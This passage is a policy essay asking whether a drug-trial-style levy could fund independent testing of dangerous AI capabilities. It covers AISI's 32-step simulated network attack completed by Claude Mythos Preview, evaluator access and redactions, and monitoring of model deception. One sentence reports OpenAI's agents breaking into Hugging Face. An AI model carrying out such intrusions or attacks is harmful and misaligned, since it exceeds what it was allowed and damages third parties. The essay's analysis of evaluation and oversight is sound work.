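| Spain: independent clinical research calls | Drug companies and taxpayers | Pharmacy sales to the health service | Carlos III institute chooses themes, researchers propose trials | €18.8 million in 2024 | Calls every year from 2022 to 2026 |
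| US: PCORI | Insurers and self-insured plans, plus federal money | People covered | PCORI and researchers | $384 million from the fee per 100 million people covered | Comparative studies such as ADAPTABLE |
| UK: VPAG investment fund | Drug companies | Sales of branded medicines | Companies, for their own trials | About £80 million if spread over five years | 20 regional centres and 14 in general practice |
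| UK: HTA programme | Taxpayers | General taxation | HTA advisers and researchers | Part of the NIHR's budget | Trials such as Persephone |
| Belgium: KCE Trials | Taxpayers | General taxation | KCE and researchers | €10 million | Randomised trials in several centres since 2016 |

A country can run a serious programme without a levy, and having a levy doesn't guarantee one. Of the three European programmes with comparable figures, Belgium's spends the most per inhabitant. Its €10 million comes to about 85 cents for each of the country's nearly 12 million people, compared with about 38 cents in Spain. Italy's new research money would come to 32 cents per person if AIFA spent all of it, but the agency spent an average of only 8 cents from 2022 to 2025.

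The case for a levy is stronger if it brings in money that research would not otherwise have received. This is hard to show even in Spain, where the levy is large. The Carlos III institute expected €75.0 million from companies in each of its 2021, 2022 and 2023 budgets. The 2022 and 2023 budgets are in the institute's *Presupuestos Generales del Estado* and its 2023 edition. In 2023 the institute also expected about €371 million from its parent ministry, part of it temporary European recovery money. If the ministry gives the institute less because companies pay more, the levy mainly relieves taxpayers. Working out how much the levy added would require comparing the ministry's payments before and after it began, and allowing for what happened to other research budgets.

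Earmarking may still make the money safer. The €75.0 million stayed the same for three budgets, while European recovery funds rose and fell. The rate of PCORI's fee rises automatically, and apart from the lapse in 2019, the fee has been guaranteed for several years at a time. The Belgian government at first promised only two years of funding. But Britain's HTA programme has run on tax money since the 1990s, and Italy's AIFA left tens of millions unspent despite its protected income.

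No important trial seems to have been one that only a levy could finance. Taxes have paid for the same kinds of comparison, including a trastuzumab trial much larger than Italy's. A levy can make companies share the cost, and it may help where a finance ministry would refuse to start a programme. It also gives companies a financial interest in its terms, which has led Spain to offer discounts to companies that invest and Britain to give companies a right to stop paying.

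## Whether a similar fund could pay for dangerous capability testing

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model could cause severe harm, or seriously help someone else cause it, for example through a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built one such test, called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's computer network. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

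In 2026 AISI gave the test to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports. With only ten attempts for each version, the improvement could be due to chance. But an attacker can try again after a failure, so even the lower rate matters. At a 30% success rate, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

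$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

Whoever designs such a test can influence the result about as much as the sponsor of a drug trial can. A developer that wants to release a model usually benefits if the model looks harmless, and allowing few attempts makes that more likely. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, while thirty will all fail only 4% of the time. A small computing budget has a similar effect. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and performance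 was still improving at that limit.

Developers may also make these choices simply because computing is expensive. Some may even prefer an alarming result, since a model that can find weaknesses in networks is useful to the people who defend them. Nobody seems to have compared developers' own tests with independent ones the way Cochrane's reviewers compared drug trials, so the size of any bias is unknown.

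### Who runs the tests and who pays

Developers test their own models and invite outsiders to test some of them before release. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside teams used their own methods, so they had more independence than a contractor that follows a company's protocol. But the developer still decides whom to invite and when they can start.

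Governments pay for institutes such as AISI, and donors pay for most of the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy used to be less strict, and one of its staff wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

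METR does accept free access to the companies' models, which it needs to use heavily. It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Still, METR already avoids the financial tie between evaluator and developer that a pooled fund is supposed to remove. It relies on a wide range of foundations, pooled charitable funds and individual donors. Other evaluators may find such support harder to attract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the problem was "as always" money, and that evaluators needed a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report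 reposted by Formosa Deportiva).

### Two voluntary funds and a European contract

The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing to an industry-financed pool for this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it has raised a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The same four companies founded the Forum, which is an industry association.

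In its first round, in 2024, the fund gave grants to researchers it had approached about new ways to evaluate models. For the second, it asked for proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025 it announced 11 grants worth over $5 million in total (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The average grant, roughly $450,000, is close to what AIFA paid per study in its first years. One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Another went to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to assess the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

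These are useful subjects, but the fund lacks the independent management and secure income of a good pooled fund. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, now manages the grants for testing their products. The companies can also stop contributing. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects and has not said whether anyone will add more.

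The fund has also supported only research on models already in use, a condition stated in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This avoids arguments about access to unreleased models, but it also means a grant can't help decide whether a model is safe to release. A drug fund with the same rule could still pay for nearly all the missing trials, such as those comparing six months of tablets with twelve, because they use drugs already on the market.

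Britain has a pool with a more independent manager. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others, according to a government announcement reproduced on the website Granted AI. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round gave grants to 60 projects, out of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The project pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, so it does not fund tests of particular models. But it shows that a developer will put money into a pool that a public body controls, at least when the research is unlikely to embarrass the developer.

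The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, buys expertise with public money. METR has a contract to help it with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and describes the contract as a small part of its income. The work seems to consist of technical advice, and no test results from it appear to be public. The arrangement resembles a publicly commissioned trial because the AI Office decides what it needs to know and pays someone to help find out.

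### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages developers to use outside auditors or evaluators. Two and a half months later, Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI, but both companies still controlled what outsiders could publish.

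In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

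OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in November. Their terms vary a good deal. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

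| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Approval before publication |
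| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Which staff Apollo can interview, and what to withhold for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Approval of each evaluator, redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not provide "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months and plans two reports.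 Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but has not kept Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Both comments are in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

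Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva, two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

A project that began before the September pledges best shows what close access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from public information.

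They can't fully check it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. But METR was free to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

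Most of these assessments examine whether models deceive their developers and whether the developers would notice, not whether a model could take over a network. The terms of access still matter for dangerous capability tests, which need access to the same models. All of this access depends on the developers' consent. Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers that could change this, but nobody seems to have published an audit under it yet.

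### What carries over from drug trials

A pooled fund would be most useful where a developer now pays its evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, directly, while the non-profits in its pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If the fee came from a pool, Accenture would no longer risk losing it by displeasing Anthropic, but it would still have the joint business to protect. A fund would have to exclude bidders with such interests, as Rodwin proposed for laboratories that earn most of their income from drug companies.

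Pooling also works less well with few payers. Many drug companies contribute to Italy's fund, so none accounts for much of the total. Most of the money from a levy on AI developers would come from a handful of very large firms. If one firm supplied a third of a voluntary fund, the fund's managers would consider that firm's reaction before commissioning a test that might delay its next release. Compulsory payments reduce this problem because the firm can't stop paying, though it can still lobby to change the law.

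A public body can also run tests that developers have little reason to run. AISI tested models from competing developers on the same 32-step attack, much as a head-to-head trial compares competing drugs. A fund could repeat such tests on older models as people find better ways to use them. A company that has moved on to a newer product gains little from learning that its old one is more dangerous than it thought.

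The tests are partly a public good. Once AISI has built a simulated network, it can test every new model on it at little extra cost, whereas a developer deciding whether to build one considers only its own benefit. Developers could train their models on the answers if everything were published, so a public body would do better to share the tests under strict conditions than to post them all online.

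Contracts can also require publication, as AIFA's now do, and require evaluators to register their plans beforehand. A plan could state how many attempts the evaluator would allow, how much computing power each could use and what would count as success. Without one, an evaluator could run the test under several sets of conditions and report only the most striking result. The American heart trials suggest that independent researchers need to register their plans too. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would be a step towards this.

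### Access, speed and secrecy

An Italian hospital that wants to compare two drugs on the market can buy them. The manufacturers may refuse to help, but they can't stop the trial. Anyone can also pay to use a released AI model, but developers usually fit the public version with filters that block dangerous requests. To test what the model could do without those filters, an evaluator needs a special version from the developer.

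An unreleased model is even harder to test, because the evaluator needs the developer's consent unless the law grants access. Even good access comes with conditions. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies each shared their most capable internal model and then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

Money from a levy would not by itself give evaluators access to AI models. A fund could offer METR another $20 million, and OpenAI could still limit METR's evaluators to a few models and approved staff. Companies that paid the levy might claim to have done their part. A law that created a fund would therefore also need to give its evaluators a right of access. The EU's AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That power may help evaluators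 more than the money from any likely levy.

AI also changes much faster than medicine. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. AIFA's early rare-disease projects took a median of 74 months from contract to publication, long enough for the leading model to change about 46 times at that rate.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because testing an AI doesn't require waiting years for patients to relapse. METR finished its work at Anthropic in eleven weeks, and AISI published its results on Mythos Preview while the model was still new. The delay comes mainly from how funds award money. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to go from requesting proposals to announcing grants, long enough for the leading model to change seven times. AIFA took almost four years to settle its 2012 call.

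A fund for AI testing would have to keep teams under contract, ready to test each important model as it appears. Competitive calls would still suit the slower work of designing new tests, which will be needed continually because models improve until the old ones are too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. AISI expects simulated networks without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart.

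Test results would also be harder to publish safely. Everyone benefits from reading the details of a trial that shows six months of tablets is enough, but a full account of how a model planned a biological attack could help someone carry one out. Details of training methods may also be dangerous to release. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces remarks by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions in METR's report. He said that the redacted details might give other developers a roadmap for moving faster and were also commercially sensitive, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

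An outsider can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular deletion. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem when they read companies' confidential files and publish an assessment. A public fund could do the same. Evaluators would give it the complete results, and it would publish the score, the number of attempts and a general description of the method. Officials with no shares in the developer would decide what was too dangerous to publish. They might be too cautious, but they would have less reason to hide something just because it was embarrassing.

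### A shortage of evaluators, and the Italian levy as a yardstick

Qualified people may be scarcer than money. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and six of its employees are now based at Anthropic. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers investigated, two of them from METR. They had only six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the output of the agents used for the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

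The Italian levy gives a rough idea of what a fund of similar relative size could buy. In 2022 companies declared about €526 million of promotion, so the 5% and the extra 2% together raised about €36.8 million. AIFA booked €3.5 million of research contributions that year. Total spending on medicines in Italy, public and private, was about €34.1 billion, according to Maurmo, Ruta and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-pocket pharmaceutical expenditure and potential misuse of public resources*. The two fractions are

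$$\frac{36.8}{34{,}100} \approx 0.108\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.5}{34{,}100} \approx 0.0103\%.$$

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at above $65 billion a year, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was running at nearly $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both figures are yearly rates based on recent months, not revenue for a full year. If the two companies' combined revenue is taken as $135 billion, the first fraction gives about $146 million a year and the second about $14 million.

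Italy did not choose its rate with AI in mind, and nobody has shown that testing AI should cost the same share of sales as trials of medicines. The calculation also compares one country's drug spending with two companies' worldwide revenue. Still, a fund that raised money as Italy does and spent it on research as slowly would pay evaluators less than a tenth of what it raised.

Even $14 million a year would be a lot for this field, since the AI Safety Fund has raised roughly that much, or somewhat less, in three years. If an experienced evaluator costs $500,000 a year with overheads (an invented but plausible figure), $14 million would employ 28 people, slightly more than METR's listed technical staff. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so 28 people could in principle do around 50 such assessments a year. The larger sum would employ 292 people, but it isn't clear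 that so many suitable evaluators exist.

A fund that grew too quickly would probably hire people away from METR, AISI and the developers' own safety teams. It could train new evaluators, but for the first few years it would still add less testing than it paid for. By contrast, the 2025 Italian rare-disease call attracted 100 proposals from researchers, most of whom already knew how to run medical studies.

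### Levy, taxes or a bill for each developer

The best reason to charge the industry is that developers profit from their models, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used one. A levy would also take the same share of sales from careless developers as from careful ones. Outside testing is currently voluntary, so a developer that refuses it saves money and may release its model sooner. A levy would give small evaluators a steady income that a developer could not end by withdrawing a grant. They could then hire people for several years without relying on donors' preferences.

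But Italy's experience shows that a protected income does not guarantee research. An AI fund that left its money unspent for even one year could miss several generations of models. The law would have to set deadlines for spending as well as for payment.

Taxpayers, not a levy, fund AISI, which built the 32-step attack, ran it on competing models and published the results and their limitations. This is the clearest example of what independent testing can achieve. A government institute can also work with the security services and keep dangerous findings secret. It needs no new tax, which may matter if the next few years are the most important. Everyone benefits when hospitals and banks are protected from attacks, which is the usual argument for paying from general taxation. British and Belgian taxpayers have also funded drug trials of the kind that Italy's levy supports.

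But governments have their own interests. When the British government announced OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, it linked the money to building public confidence in AI as the technology changed public services. A government courting AI companies might not welcome a finding that one of their products is dangerous. AIFA has a similar conflict of interest, because it saves money when a trial favours a cheaper treatment. In both cases, scientists outside the government should choose and assess the tests.

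Audits that each developer pays for would be the quickest to expand. The money would grow with the number of models that need testing, and commercial firms could recruit at market salaries. Auditors who returned to the same developer would also learn how its systems work, which a team can hardly do in six weeks. Companies already pay the accountants who check their books, and laws restrict the accountants' other ties to them. Accenture's work at Anthropic may show whether a large commercial firm can do this for AI. But an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient, which is the problem Rodwin described for researchers whom drug companies hire.

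The American review panel of 1977 proposed that the government hire the researchers who test a drug and bill the company. Under the same arrangement for AI, a public body would assign an evaluator to each major new model and charge the developer the full cost of testing, so the developer could not choose a friendly evaluator. If evaluators also had a legal right of access, this would probably serve tests before release better than a pooled fund, because each model would come with its own funding and nobody would have to wait for a call for proposals.

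As with drugs, the plan would leave some work unfunded, although the gap is smaller in AI. Building a new simulated network, comparing old models and training evaluators have no obvious single developer to bill. A modest levy or an ordinary public budget could cover those costs.
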